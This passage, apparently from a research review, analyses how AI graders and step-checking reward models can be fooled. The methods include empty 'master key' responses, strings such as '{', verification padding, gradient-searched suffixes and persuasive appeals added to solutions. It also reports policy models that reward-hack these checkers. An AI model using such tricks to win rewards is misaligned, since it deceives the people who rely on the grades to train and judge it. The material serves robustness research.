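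The results with reasoning, however, give some support to the idea that graders solve the problem themselves. If they do, they should accept empty responses mainly on problems they can solve. With reasoning, all four models that Zhao and colleagues tested accepted the keys most often on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, less often on MATH, and least often on AIME, the hardest. LLaMA3-8B's rates were 78%, 43% and about 8%.

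Without reasoning, the same model accepted 79%, 86% and 82%. LLaMA3-8B, a small model from 2024, could solve few AIME problems, so it is very unlikely that it accepted 82% of the empty responses by finding the right answer and matching it to the reference. Claude 4 Sonnet's results don't fit that explanation either. It accepted the keys more often on AIME than on the easier GSM8K, although it is the model that Zhao and colleagues had observed solving problems itself.

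### What else might produce a YES

A transcript from Huang and colleagues suggests another way a grader can come to accept a wrong response. The reference answer was 0.3, and the whole response was an opening brace, "{". The grader, a small model they had trained to write out its reasoning, took the number from the reference answer and put it into the response. It described the response as a set containing the single element 0.3 and concluded that {0.3} and 0.3 were equivalent.

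Something similar could happen with the word "Solution". In the prompt used by Zhao and colleagues, the reference answer comes directly after the response, so a model may treat "Solution" and "16" as parts of one finished piece of work. The layout alone cannot explain the false positives, since the version without a question has the same layout and far fewer of them. But adding the question makes the heading and number look much more like a solved exercise.

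One could test the two ideas against each other by giving the grader the tank problem, the response "Solution" and a wrong reference answer of 18. A grader that solves the problem would get 16, find that it differs from 18, and return NO, while a grader that acts as if the response contained the reference answer would return YES.

Studies of factual questions have also swapped the reference answer, but the answers being graded were genuine, not empty. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), graders often failed to follow a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training. These failures almost disappeared when the new reference agreed with the model's own belief, so the graders were evidently able to make the comparison. *Task Matters* (2025) reports a similar tendency in GPT-4o, based on 50 examples that people had also marked. It also found that knowledge conflicts reduced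 GPT-5.2's performance more than that of the other models tested, and suggests that the problem may grow with stronger models. These findings make it more plausible that graders consult their own knowledge when told to use the reference, but they don't show that this is why a grader accepts a colon as an answer.

### Thirteen ways to look like an answer

Huang and colleagues tested 16 graders on a wider range of responses. They took 471 problems from DeepScaleR, a training dataset, and devised 13 patterns of fake answer. Some had no content, such as a single symbol or 1,000 random characters. Others claimed to be correct, either in one word, in a confident opening sentence or with a justification that mentioned no mathematics. The rest included imitations of system messages, web-page code and instructions to the grader. For each problem, they drew one response at random from each pattern,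 for a total of 6,123. The table gives the share of these responses that selected graders accepted.

| Grader | Single symbols | Confident opening | Empty justification | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 44.4% | 20.8% | 77.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 30.2% | 61.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 4.5% | 37.8% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 29.5% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 18.8% |
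| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23.6% | 21.7% | 25.5% | 12.3% |
| General-Verifier | 5.9% | 22.1% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 1.9% | 7.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| xVerify-0.5B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

The specialised mathematics models did much worse than general models of the same size. Most of them also wrongly accepted an empty justification more often than an empty response, perhaps because the justification resembles the explanations that usually accompany right answers.

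Larger models generally did better here, unlike in the experiment with master keys. The average acceptance rate for the general Qwen2.5 models fell from 6.2% at 1.5 billion parameters to 1.2% at 72 billion. One exception was Qwen2.5-32B, which accepted 16.6% of the empty justifications, while the 14B and 72B models rejected them all.

### Generative and discriminative graders

The two versions of xVerify stand out because no pattern fooled either of them more than 1.1% of the time. They are the only discriminative graders in the study, and they give a verdict without writing out any reasoning first. In the separate accuracy test, the larger version accepted between 93% and 99% of correct answers, about as many as Math-Verify or slightly more, so the low fooling rates do not come from rejecting everything.

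Huang and colleagues give two explanations for why generative graders are easier to mislead than discriminative ones. First, a generative grader writes text before its verdict, and a misleading response can steer that text. Second, a discriminative grader learns only to separate right answers from wrong ones, which should encourage it to ignore surface features. A generative grader learns to produce a much wider range of text and may pick up accidental associations between style and correctness.

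The experiment with master keys suggests that the first explanation is incomplete. In the standard test, Zhao and colleagues told general-purpose models to output only YES or NO, so the models wrote no reasoning that a response could steer. Qwen2.5-72B still accepted 78.7% of the empty responses on MATH.

Training seems to matter more. Multi-sub RM, which also answers with a single word, is Qwen2.5-7B trained on 160,000 labelled examples. On MATH it accepted 0.1% of the master keys, compared with 22.1% for the model before this training, although the two used somewhat different prompts.

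Training a grader to write better reasoning may make it accept more fake answers. Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 20,000 examples of reasoning that led to a correct verdict. Its accuracy improved, but it accepted 18.8% of the fake answers, up from 12.3%, though the two models may have been given different prompts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) ran both models on the same 471 problems and found a larger gap. The trained grader accepted "{" as an answer to 63% of the problems, and the original model accepted it for 13%.

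These results favour direct verdicts learned from labelled examples, but the comparison of generative with discriminative graders covers very few models. Both discriminative graders belong to one family with its own training data, so their robustness may come as much from the data as from the form of the output. Huang and colleagues also claim that all generative graders are highly vulnerable, which goes further than their results, because Qwen2.5-72B is generative and accepted 1.2%.

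### Two verdicts on Qwen2.5-72B

That 1.2% is hard to reconcile with the first experiment. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space or a punctuation mark on 70% to 87% of MATH problems, but Huang and colleagues found that it accepted single symbols on 0.4% of theirs.

The two papers' appendices show different prompts. The prompt from Zhao and colleagues included the question and asked for a one-word verdict. Huang and colleagues say they gave untrained models only the reference answer and the response in their accuracy test, to reduce overthinking. Their prompt also told the model to reject nonsensical answers, such as random strings, and did not forbid it to reason first.

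If Huang and colleagues used the same prompt for the fake answers, the missing question could explain nearly all of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from their prompt, the 72B model's acceptance rates for the blank space and the three punctuation marks on MATH fell to between 0.9% and 6.8%. The missing question would also explain the two size effects, because a large model can't make the mistake of solving the problem itself if it hasn't been given the problem. The instruction to reject nonsense might explain some of the remaining difference.

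General-Verifier provides a rough check, since both papers describe prompts for it that include the question. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted the three punctuation marks on 1.3% to 8.3% of MATH problems, and Huang and colleagues found that it accepted single symbols 5.9% of the time. The results therefore agree for this grader, whose prompts apparently included the question in both papers, but not for the grader whose prompt apparently included it in only one.

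Huang and colleagues do not make clear whether the prompt for Qwen2.5-72B included the question. In describing the 13 patterns, they say that they paired each fake answer with the original question and the reference answer, but this may mean only that the dataset stores the three together. If the prompt did include the question, the difference must come from the other instructions, the layout or the choice of problems. On present evidence, the missing question is the most likely cause. Running the 72B model on the 471 problems with and without the question would settle this.

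On the same 471 problems, Lyu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B grader accepted "{" 69% of the time and "Thought process:" 86% of the time, whereas Huang and colleagues had measured 8.3% for single symbols with that model. Part of the gap may come from the strings, because Huang and colleagues drew at random from several symbols while Lyu and colleagues used one throughout. Lyu and colleagues found that the rate for a single string can differ from the average for its pattern by as much as 67 percentage points. Differences between the prompts may explain the rest. A false positive rate for Qwen2.5-7B therefore means little without the exact prompt and string.

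### Models released in 2026

Most of these measurements are of models from 2024 and 2025. Lyu and colleagues came closest to replicating them on newer models. They tested 14 strings, one for each of the 13 patterns and one for phrases such as "Thought process:". Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of them, so a developer whose test omitted that string would have found almost nothing wrong. The small xVerify model again did well, accepting no string more than 0.4% of the time.

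No published study appears to have repeated the ten-key experiment on the leading closed models of 2026, so the figures for GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet are weak evidence about their successors. Developers already use those successors as graders. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) uses OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna to grade mathematical answers when the reference is a description in words that no rule can match. The grader's prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the full response and the extracted answer. Using the model only for these problems limits the damage a master key could do, but they are also the problems for which it would be hardest to leave the question out of the prompt.

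## Models that check each step

A step checker grades a solution's working without a reference answer, so developers can use it on problems with no recorded answer. But the wording, order and number of steps can all affect the score.

### Where the step labels come from

Developers usually train an existing language model on solutions in which every step is labeled 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, write the target as P(y₁:ₖ is correct | x), the probability that the first k steps are correct given the problem x. For a label z and a score r, the usual training penalty is −[z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)]. If a step is correct, the penalty is 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 1.61 for a score of 0.2, so training discourages confident mistakes most strongly.

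Labelling steps by hand takes a lot of work. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that PRM800K, the most widely used set of human labels, took 800,000 judgements to cover 12,000 problems. Another method takes less human work because it needs only the known answer to each problem. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if enough of these attempts reach that answer.

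Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) object in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that automatic labelling tends to assume that a correct final answer implies correct steps. The tank solution with the irrelevant square root is a counterexample to that assumption. Juneja and colleagues train their checker against a second model that learns to write convincing errors.

Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge every step 16 times and took the majority verdict as the label. On 788 steps that they labelled by hand, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, against 76% for a single verdict. Showing the model the known answer produced slightly worse training data than the vote. The model tended to pass flawed steps when the final answer was right and to fail sound steps when the final answer was wrong. A checker trained on such labels probably learns both to judge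 the step and to predict whether the final answer is right.

The solution also has to be divided into steps. Many programs split the text at fixed markers such as "Step 1", according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and Xu and colleagues split it at line breaks. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) describes how two checkers score steps. The Qwen checker outputs a probability at each boundary between steps. The RLHFlow checker answers the question "Is this step correct?" with a plus or a minus, and the score is the probability of plus divided by the combined probability of plus and minus. With both checkers, the person or model writing the solution decides how many steps it has, and therefore how many scores go into the total.

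### From step scores to one score

Suppose a checker scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.2 and 0.95. The student then adds a closing sentence such as "This confirms the result", which scores 0.98. The table shows the results of applying four rules to these invented scores, and to the same scores with the weak step last.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.2, 0.95 | With the closing sentence | 0.9, 0.95, 0.2 | With the closing sentence |
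|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.683 | 0.758 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.168 |

The closing sentence can raise the overall score under both the last-score rule and the mean. Under the last-score rule, the increase is largest when the mistake comes at the end, because the sentence replaces a score of 0.2 with one of 0.98. For the mean, Shihab and Afrin show that adding m steps with a mean score of ū to k steps with a mean of r̄ changes the overall mean by exactly m/(k + m) × (ū − r̄). In the example this is ¼ × (0.98 − 0.683) = 0.074. Nine such sentences would bring the mean to 0.91.

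These checkers score each step from the text up to that point, so the closing sentence cannot change the weak step's score of 0.2 or raise the minimum or the product. Text placed before the weak step can still change its score.

The two safer rules also have drawbacks. The product falls with every step that scores below 1, so 30 sound steps at 0.98 each give a total of only 0.55, and a harmless remark can lower the mark. Under the minimum rule, one mistaken low score ruins the mark of a correct solution. The mark also stays low when a student writes 18, notices the slip and corrects it to 16. The last-score rule can give this student a high mark. It suits a checker that estimates the chance of success, since each score should already take earlier errors into account, but this depends on how well the checker tracks them.

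### Padding under two rules

Shihab and Afrin compared the mean with the minimum on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open step checker. They used a search program to try 45 edits on each of 107 correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The edits changed the final answer to a wrong one, and most also added text, such as fluent "verification" steps. An edit counted as a success only if it made the answer wrong and raised the total score.

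Under the mean rule, 44 edits succeeded, compared with one under the minimum rule. The largest gain under the mean was 0.294. Successes under the mean came from about one problem in six, and gains above 0.1 came from fewer than one in 25, so the typical effect is small even under this weaker rule.

They then replaced the persuasive additions with empty filler and restatements of the goal. This time 47 edits succeeded, all of them padded. Edits that corrupted the solution in other ways, such as dropping a step, never raised the score without padding. The added text therefore only has to score above the average of the other steps, and doesn't need to argue for the wrong answer.

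On the harder problems of MATH-500, 41 edits succeeded under the mean step score, with a largest gain of 0.232, and 19 succeeded under the minimum, with a largest gain of 0.020. The minimum can rise because the edits also rewrite the final answer and can change the lowest-scoring step.

With the RLHFlow checker, no edit produced a gain above 0.005, so averaging the scores does not by itself make a checker easy to exploit. A test of a Skywork checker returned a gain of exactly zero every time. Shihab and Afrin excluded this result because the zeros came from software that could not read the checker's scores, and so were not evidence of robustness.

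### Eight edits and two checkers

Tiwari and colleagues tested a wider range of edits, each on a 7-billion-parameter checker from the Qwen family and one from the Skywork family. Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, builds on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts located the first error, if there was one. Four of the edits should not change the score. They reword, add words, remove words or reorder a sentence within a step. The other four make the solution wrong for the question or impossible to judge. They pair the solution with an unrelated question, change the numbers in the question, insert an unfounded assumption into the working, or remove the question.

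GPT-4o wrote the edits and checked that each had its intended effect. People then reviewed the pairs whose scores had moved by more than 0.5. This review can catch an edit that was meant to be harmless but broke the solution. It is less likely to catch an edit that was meant to do damage but didn't, because the score would hardly move. One of the published examples adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, which might not affect the result. Some of the checkers' apparent misses may therefore be correct judgments.

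The table gives the mean change in score, with the standard deviation in brackets. As before, the total is the lowest step score for Qwen and the last step score for Skywork.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | −0.01 (0.03) | −0.02 (0.05) |
| More words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.03 (0.06) |
| Fewer words | −0.01 (0.02) | −0.04 (0.07) |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 (0.08) | −0.02 (0.05) |
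| Unrelated question | −0.32 (0.35) | −0.20 (0.25) |
| Changed numbers | −0.85 (0.25) | −0.45 (0.30) |
| Unfounded assumption | −0.78 (0.35) | −0.15 (0.30) |
| Question removed | −0.07 (0.15) | −0.20 (0.25) |

Changes of wording moved most scores by less than 0.1, while the effects of harmful edits varied much more. Changed numbers had the largest effect on both checkers' scores. Unfounded assumptions also had a strong effect on Qwen's scores but often left Skywork's unchanged. Qwen's scores fell by 0.78 on average for these assumptions, with many falling by the full 1 and many others not changing. If every score had either fallen by 1 or stayed the same, Qwen would have detected about four in five of the assumptions.

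Comparing the raw drops may be unfair to Skywork. Scores cannot fall below zero, so a mean drop of 0.85 means Qwen's starting scores averaged at least 0.85. If Skywork's scores started lower, they had less room to fall, and it would be better to compare each drop as a share of the starting score.

The results for unrelated questions contradict each other. According to the text and figures, Skywork reliably detects the mismatch, with most scores falling by about 0.8, while Qwen's scores stay close to their original values. In the table, however, Qwen's scores fall further than Skywork's. The table gives Skywork a mean change of −0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most 15% of its scores could have fallen by 0.8 or more. Skywork's entries for unrelated and removed questions are also identical, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the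 two checkers have opposite weaknesses and might work well together, but this depends heavily on the contradictory results. In the table, Qwen reacts more strongly than Skywork to every harmful edit except the removal of the question.

The stability under rewording also has limits. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five step checkers in an earlier paper, *EST-PRM*, using 4,687 solutions, about half of which contained a planted error. They added steps that restated or verified earlier ones, reordered steps where the logic allowed, and inserted words such as "clearly". None of these edits changed the final answer. The table shows how often the score rose by more than a tenth of its original value.

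| Checker | Correlation with correctness before editing | Added steps | Moved steps | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Qwen barely responded to extra words in PRM-BiasBench, but its score rose in nearly half of these tests when solutions gained extra steps. An extra step adds a score to the total, while extra words inside a step don't. The rule for combining step scores also matters. Tiwari and colleagues used Qwen's lowest step score, while Shihab and colleagues explain their results in terms of averaging. The measure may also make the effect look larger than it is. If a wrong solution's score goes from 0.050 to 0.056, that counts as a rise of more than 10%,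 though both scores are too low for the solution to be accepted.

The figures for moved steps need some caution, because human annotators judged 11.3% of the rearrangements in their sample invalid. RLHFlow's low rates are also only weak evidence in its favor, because its scores had little relation to correctness.

### Searching for text that raises the score

To search for the most damaging text they could add, Tiwari and colleagues used the checker's own gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the score. In outline, the search maximises

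(1/|B|) Σ R(q, τ ⊕ e) − λΩ(e)

where B is a set of flawed solutions, R is the checker's total score for solution τ to question q, and e is the added text. The same added text has to work on every solution in the set. It consists of k tokens, the words or fragments of words that a language model reads.

A gradient search works by changing quantities gradually, which is impossible with discrete tokens. The search therefore starts with a blend of all possible tokens at each position and adjusts the proportions to raise the average score. The second term penalises blends using Ω, the entropy of the proportions, which is 0.69 for an even mix of two tokens and 0 for a single token. The weight λ grows over 1,000 rounds until each position is almost entirely one token.

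The search used eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024. Tiwari and colleagues then tried the resulting text on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2025, with these average scores:

| Checker | No added text | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

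A 100-token suffix tripled the smaller Skywork checker's average score on problems not used in the search. The suffixes were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore". They still worked after small changes to their tokens, so an attacker would not need one exact string. The larger Skywork checker's score changed by less than 0.1, and Qwen's did not rise meaningfully.

With only eight solutions on each side, the small differences in the table carry almost no information. Skywork-1.5B's rise of 0.619 is too large to dismiss, but one test this small does not show how often the suffix would work elsewhere.

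The comparison between Qwen and Skywork is weaker still. For Skywork, the added text came after the solution, where the last-score rule gives it direct control of the total. For Qwen, it went between the question and the solution, because text after the first wrong step cannot raise a minimum. Tiwari and colleagues credit the minimum rule with Qwen's resistance, which is plausible, but the two tests also differed in the model and the position of the text, so they can't isolate the rule's effect. Skywork-7B had the same rule and placement as Skywork-1.5B and was hardly affected, so the last-score rule alone does not make a checker easy to attack.

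The search may also have failed on Qwen. On the eight solutions used for the search, Qwen's average score was 0.658 with no added text and 0.437 with the best 100 tokens. The search was meant to find the highest score but ended well below where it started, so it did not find the worst case. A better method might still succeed, so these results put a lower limit on how far added text can raise a score but do little to establish the upper limit.

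### Fluency, consistency and logic

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current step checkers detect fluency more than they verify reasoning. They base this on these experiments and on training runs in which a policy model earned high scores while solving almost no problems. Their conclusion fits some of the evidence, but their own benchmark results weigh against it as a general claim.

Swapping the question or changing its numbers leaves the solution the same word for word, so a checker that measured only fluency would return the same score. Qwen's score fell by an average of 0.85 when the numbers changed. The planted errors in *EST-PRM* also suggest that checkers measure more than fluency. Shihab and colleagues reviewed 200 of the corrupted solutions and found that 98% had kept the style of the original, yet the scores of four checkers still correlated with correctness at about 0.4. That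 correlation is weak, since correctness accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in scores, but a checker that judged only style should have shown almost none.

PRM-BiasBench also lacks the most direct test of the claim, which would be to rewrite a correct solution in clumsy, ungrammatical prose without changing the mathematics. If the score fell, fluency would clearly matter. GPT-4o's rewordings are as fluent as the originals, so stable scores under rewording don't show whether fluency affects a checker's scores. The suffixes that fooled Skywork-1.5B are hardly fluent, which suggests that this checker responds to words that often accompany good solutions, whether or not those words form a sentence.

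Xu and colleagues had earlier proposed a different explanation, that these models judge whether a solution is consistent with itself and with the question, without following how the question leads to the solution. They tested Skywork and RLHFlow models using the last-score rule. In one experiment, they measured how well a checker picks the best of several attempts at the same problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

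| Input to the checker | Skywork-7B, best of 16 | RLHFlow, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No checker, one attempt | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 67.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of the steps removed | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| Second half of the steps removed | 64.5 | 29.7 |
| Unrelated question | 64.7 | 23.2 |

Both checkers kept most of their value when the question was removed but lost it when the question was replaced with an unrelated one, and RLHFlow's choices then became worse than a single attempt. Skywork-7B performed far better with a missing question than with an unrelated one. This fits the text of PRM-BiasBench better than its table, which contradicts the text by showing the same effect for both edits. The comparison is indirect because one study measures rankings and the other measures scores.

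Removing the question had only a small effect, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the models do not really rely on understanding it. But a careful person might also do about as well without the question. Someone who had never seen the tank problem could still rank ten solutions to it, because most would mention 240 litres and 15 litres a minute, and a faulty division would be visible. All the attempts also answer the same question, so the checker only has to decide which is better. The result shows that a solution often contains enough information to judge it by, but not whether the checker would use the question when it needed to.

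Consistency explains more of the evidence than fluency does. In both studies, changing the numbers in the question had some of the largest effects, and a checker could notice such a change without following the argument, by looking for the solution's numbers in the question. The solution with the irrelevant square root would pass the same test, since it takes 240 and 15 from the question, calculates correctly and ends with the right number of minutes. Neither study includes an edit like this, in which every step is true and the numbers match but the method is nonsense. Such edits would show whether a step checker follows the reasoning or only looks for conflicts.

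### Checkers that write before they score

The step checkers discussed so far write no reasoning. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a hybrid in which some generative checkers write a critique and then add a numerical score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that generative graders perform better on unfamiliar data than discriminative ones. But misleading text is a different problem, and the generative answer checkers that Huang and colleagues tested were easier to fool.

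Rahman and colleagues trained two step checkers from the same 14-billion-parameter model, using labels from the same voting method. On ProcessBench, the checker that wrote only its verdicts scored 67.5, the one that explained each verdict before giving it scored 65.7, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and on flawed solutions. Writing out reasons did not help this checker find errors in ordinary solutions. Rahman and colleagues also found that policy models exploit generative step checkers in distinct ways.

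A control in *EST-PRM* comes closest to a 2026 test with irrelevant text. Shihab and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model not specially trained to grade, to judge the steps of each solution. Adding redundant steps lowered the correlation between its judgements and correctness by 0.010, from 0.340. The same edit lowered Qwen's correlation by 0.089, from 0.434, and Math-Shepherd's by 0.128, from 0.381. Moving steps and adding confident words also had little effect on the general-purpose model.

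This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that written reasoning protects a checker. The general model differs from the step checkers in its training and prompt as well as its output format. If it scored each solution as a whole, extra steps also could not raise its score by raising an average across steps, which could explain the difference even if the model is no better at judging the mathematics. Shihab and colleagues treat the general model as a control and do not recommend such models over trained step checkers.

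No published study appears to have run PRM-BiasBench on a checker trained to explain its verdicts. Rahman and colleagues' two checkers would suit such a test well, because they share a base model and a labelling method and differ mainly in whether they write reasons. The token search would be harder to repeat, because it follows the gradient of a numerical score, and a checker that samples a paragraph of text before its verdict has no such gradient.

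## Irrelevant wording and persuasion in solutions that receive marks

A grader that awards marks receives any padding, confident phrasing or remarks to the examiner along with the mathematics. Programs that mark essays and short written answers had this problem before people used language models for grading.

### Essays and short answers

Les Perelman, a critic of automated essay scoring, built BABEL, a program that combines three keywords with obscure words to generate meaningless essays. Education Week (2014) reported that a nonsense essay he submitted scored 5.4 out of 6, in the 90th percentile. In *BABEL Generator*, Perelman reports high scores on every platform he tried, including e-rater, which supplies one of the two marks for essays in the Graduate Record Exam. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, he argues that this happens because such programs measure numerical stand-ins for good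 writing, which anyone can insert into incoherent text.

ETS, the company behind e-rater, responded with a filter for BABEL essays. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, found that it could flag these essays without harming genuine ones, but warned that BABEL is only one way to game a grader. Perelman replied that the filter solved a problem that did not exist, because BABEL was a research tool that students could not use. He has a point, since a filter for one generator's output does not change what earns a high score from e-rater.

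Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, added song lyrics, extracts from speeches, unrelated facts or repeated sentences to 2,600 essays by high-school students. They then compared five scoring programs with 200 human raters. More than 90% of the raters gave an essay a lower mark when song lyrics were added, and the average drop was about a third.

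The programs differed widely. LSTM-MoT lowered the mark for 91% of the essays with added text, while Memory-Nets raised it for about half. Overall, relevant and irrelevant additions had similar effects. Kabra and colleagues also submitted BABEL essays, which should have scored zero, and report that almost all the programs gave them at least 60% of the marks. Their table supports this for at most three of the five programs. The worst, based on the language model BERT, gave between 87% and 97% of the maximum, although its developers had designed it to detect off-topic essays.

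*Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) describes a later detector that could pick out essays with several of these edits. Repeated sentences, the edit that human raters penalised least, were relatively hard for it to detect in one dataset.

Marks for short answers depend more on content and less on style, but the programs that assign them were no harder to fool. In *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020) generated 25,000 wrong answers to ten school questions. Many of the answers were random characters or shuffled words. A program using simple statistical features rejected 77% of the wrong answers on average, and a neural network rejected 53%, although the neural network agreed better with human markers on real answers. The simpler program gave full credit to the string in the paper's title because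 it contains pairs of letters, such as "kg", that are common in correct answers.

Less conspicuous edits also mislead graders. In *Cheating Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Filighera and colleagues (2022) inserted adjectives and adverbs into wrong answers, which reduced the graders' accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, and by more than 20 in the worst case. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) studies how medical students who are unsure of an answer try to game automated short-answer graders.

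Most of these programs are of an earlier kind that learned which features went with high marks by training on answers people had already marked. A general-purpose language model instead receives written marking instructions and can apply them to any problem. The older percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often such a model makes mistakes.

### Seven kinds of persuasion

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 14 general-purpose language models as graders of mathematics. They took up to 100 problems from each of five benchmarks and 40 from a sixth, the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, logic or notation. Each grader received the problem and the solution, but no reference answer, and gave a single score from 0 to 5 covering correctness, clarity, completeness and precision. The prompt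 forbade any explanation.

The researchers then added persuasive language to the same solutions and had the graders mark them again. They used seven techniques, based on Aristotle's division of persuasion into appeals to logic, emotion and character, and wrote five versions of each. Unlike prompt injections, almost all of the sentences appeal to the grader without giving it orders.

The table covers four of the graders (Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) on six benchmarks, which makes 24 cases for each technique. A case counts as a success if the average mark on that benchmark went up at all. Hwang and colleagues report the average rise for only the successful cases, so the last column adds the average change over all 24, calculated from their results.

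| Technique | Content of the added sentence | Cases with a rise | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The grader has approved similar work before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and hopes for fair treatment in return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Approval fits the grader's nature as a logical model | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
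| Authority | A mathematics expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The grader is perceptive enough to see the solution's merits | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer did their best despite difficulties | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

The percentages are shares of the original mark. For a solution with 3.5 marks, the average effect of an appeal to consistency is about 0.11 of a mark. The largest rise in the 24 cases was 8.0%, when the average mark GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on the AMC problems went from 3.88 to 4.19. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the oldest of the four graders, and the AMC set is the smallest benchmark.

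GPT-4o responded differently. The average mark it gave rose in only 14 of 42 cases and fell by 0.7% across all of them. Claiming that most people agree with the solution lowered its marks on every benchmark, by as much as 6.5%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that none of the models is robust, which is true in the sense that irrelevant text changed their marks. But a student who used one of the seven techniques at random on GPT-4o would probably get a lower mark.

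### What the added sentences have in common

Marks may be low after appeals to pity because all five versions of the appeal admit that the solution could have faults. These solutions do have faults, so it is reasonable for a grader to treat the admission as evidence, even if it adds nothing to the mathematics.

The appeals to reciprocity do the reverse. All five describe the solution as clear, well organised or properly reasoned, and the grader is prompted to assess clarity. The higher marks may therefore come from this praise rather than from the appeal to reciprocity. One could test this by adding the praise without the appeal for fair treatment.

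Hwang and colleagues report no control with a neutral extra sentence, so part of each change might come from the added length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the pity sentences are about as long as the reciprocity sentences and had the opposite effect. The size of each effect is still uncertain. If any extra sentence raised marks by 1%, the true effect of consistency would be nearer 2% than 3%, and pity would lower marks by more than the table shows.

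The researchers also conclude that larger models are not much safer. They point out that persuasion raised the marks of Llama 3.1 70B more often than those of the 8B version. Their results for Qwen2.5 suggest that this depends on the technique. When the solution cited an expert, the average rise over the six benchmarks fell steadily with size:

| Technique | 1B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
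| Authority | 8.6% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Consistency | 3.7% | 8.5% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Appeals to consistency show no such trend with model size, though the two largest models still did better than the 3B and 7B models. A developer who tested only fake endorsements would conclude that using a bigger model solves the problem.

### Combinations, comparisons and warnings

Hwang and colleagues ran three further experiments with Qwen2.5-14B as the grader. In the first, they tried all 21 pairs of techniques. The best pair, consistency with identity, raised marks by an average of 7.8% over the six benchmarks, or about 0.27 of a mark. Used separately, the two techniques had raised this grader's marks by 2.4% and 1.5%, so the combined effect was about twice the sum of the separate ones. Choosing the best pair exaggerates the figure somewhat, but even the tenth-best pair raised the average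 on every benchmark by at least 3.7%.

The second experiment asked the grader to choose the better of two solutions to each of 100 problems from the MATH benchmark. Solution A won 36% of the comparisons, solution B won 41%, and the rest were ties. With an appeal to consistency added to A, A won 42% and B won 40.5%. Hwang and colleagues correctly describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but almost all of A's extra wins came from ties, so the appeal seems to have worked mainly as a tie-breaker. An appeal to pity again backfired, raising B's share to 45%.

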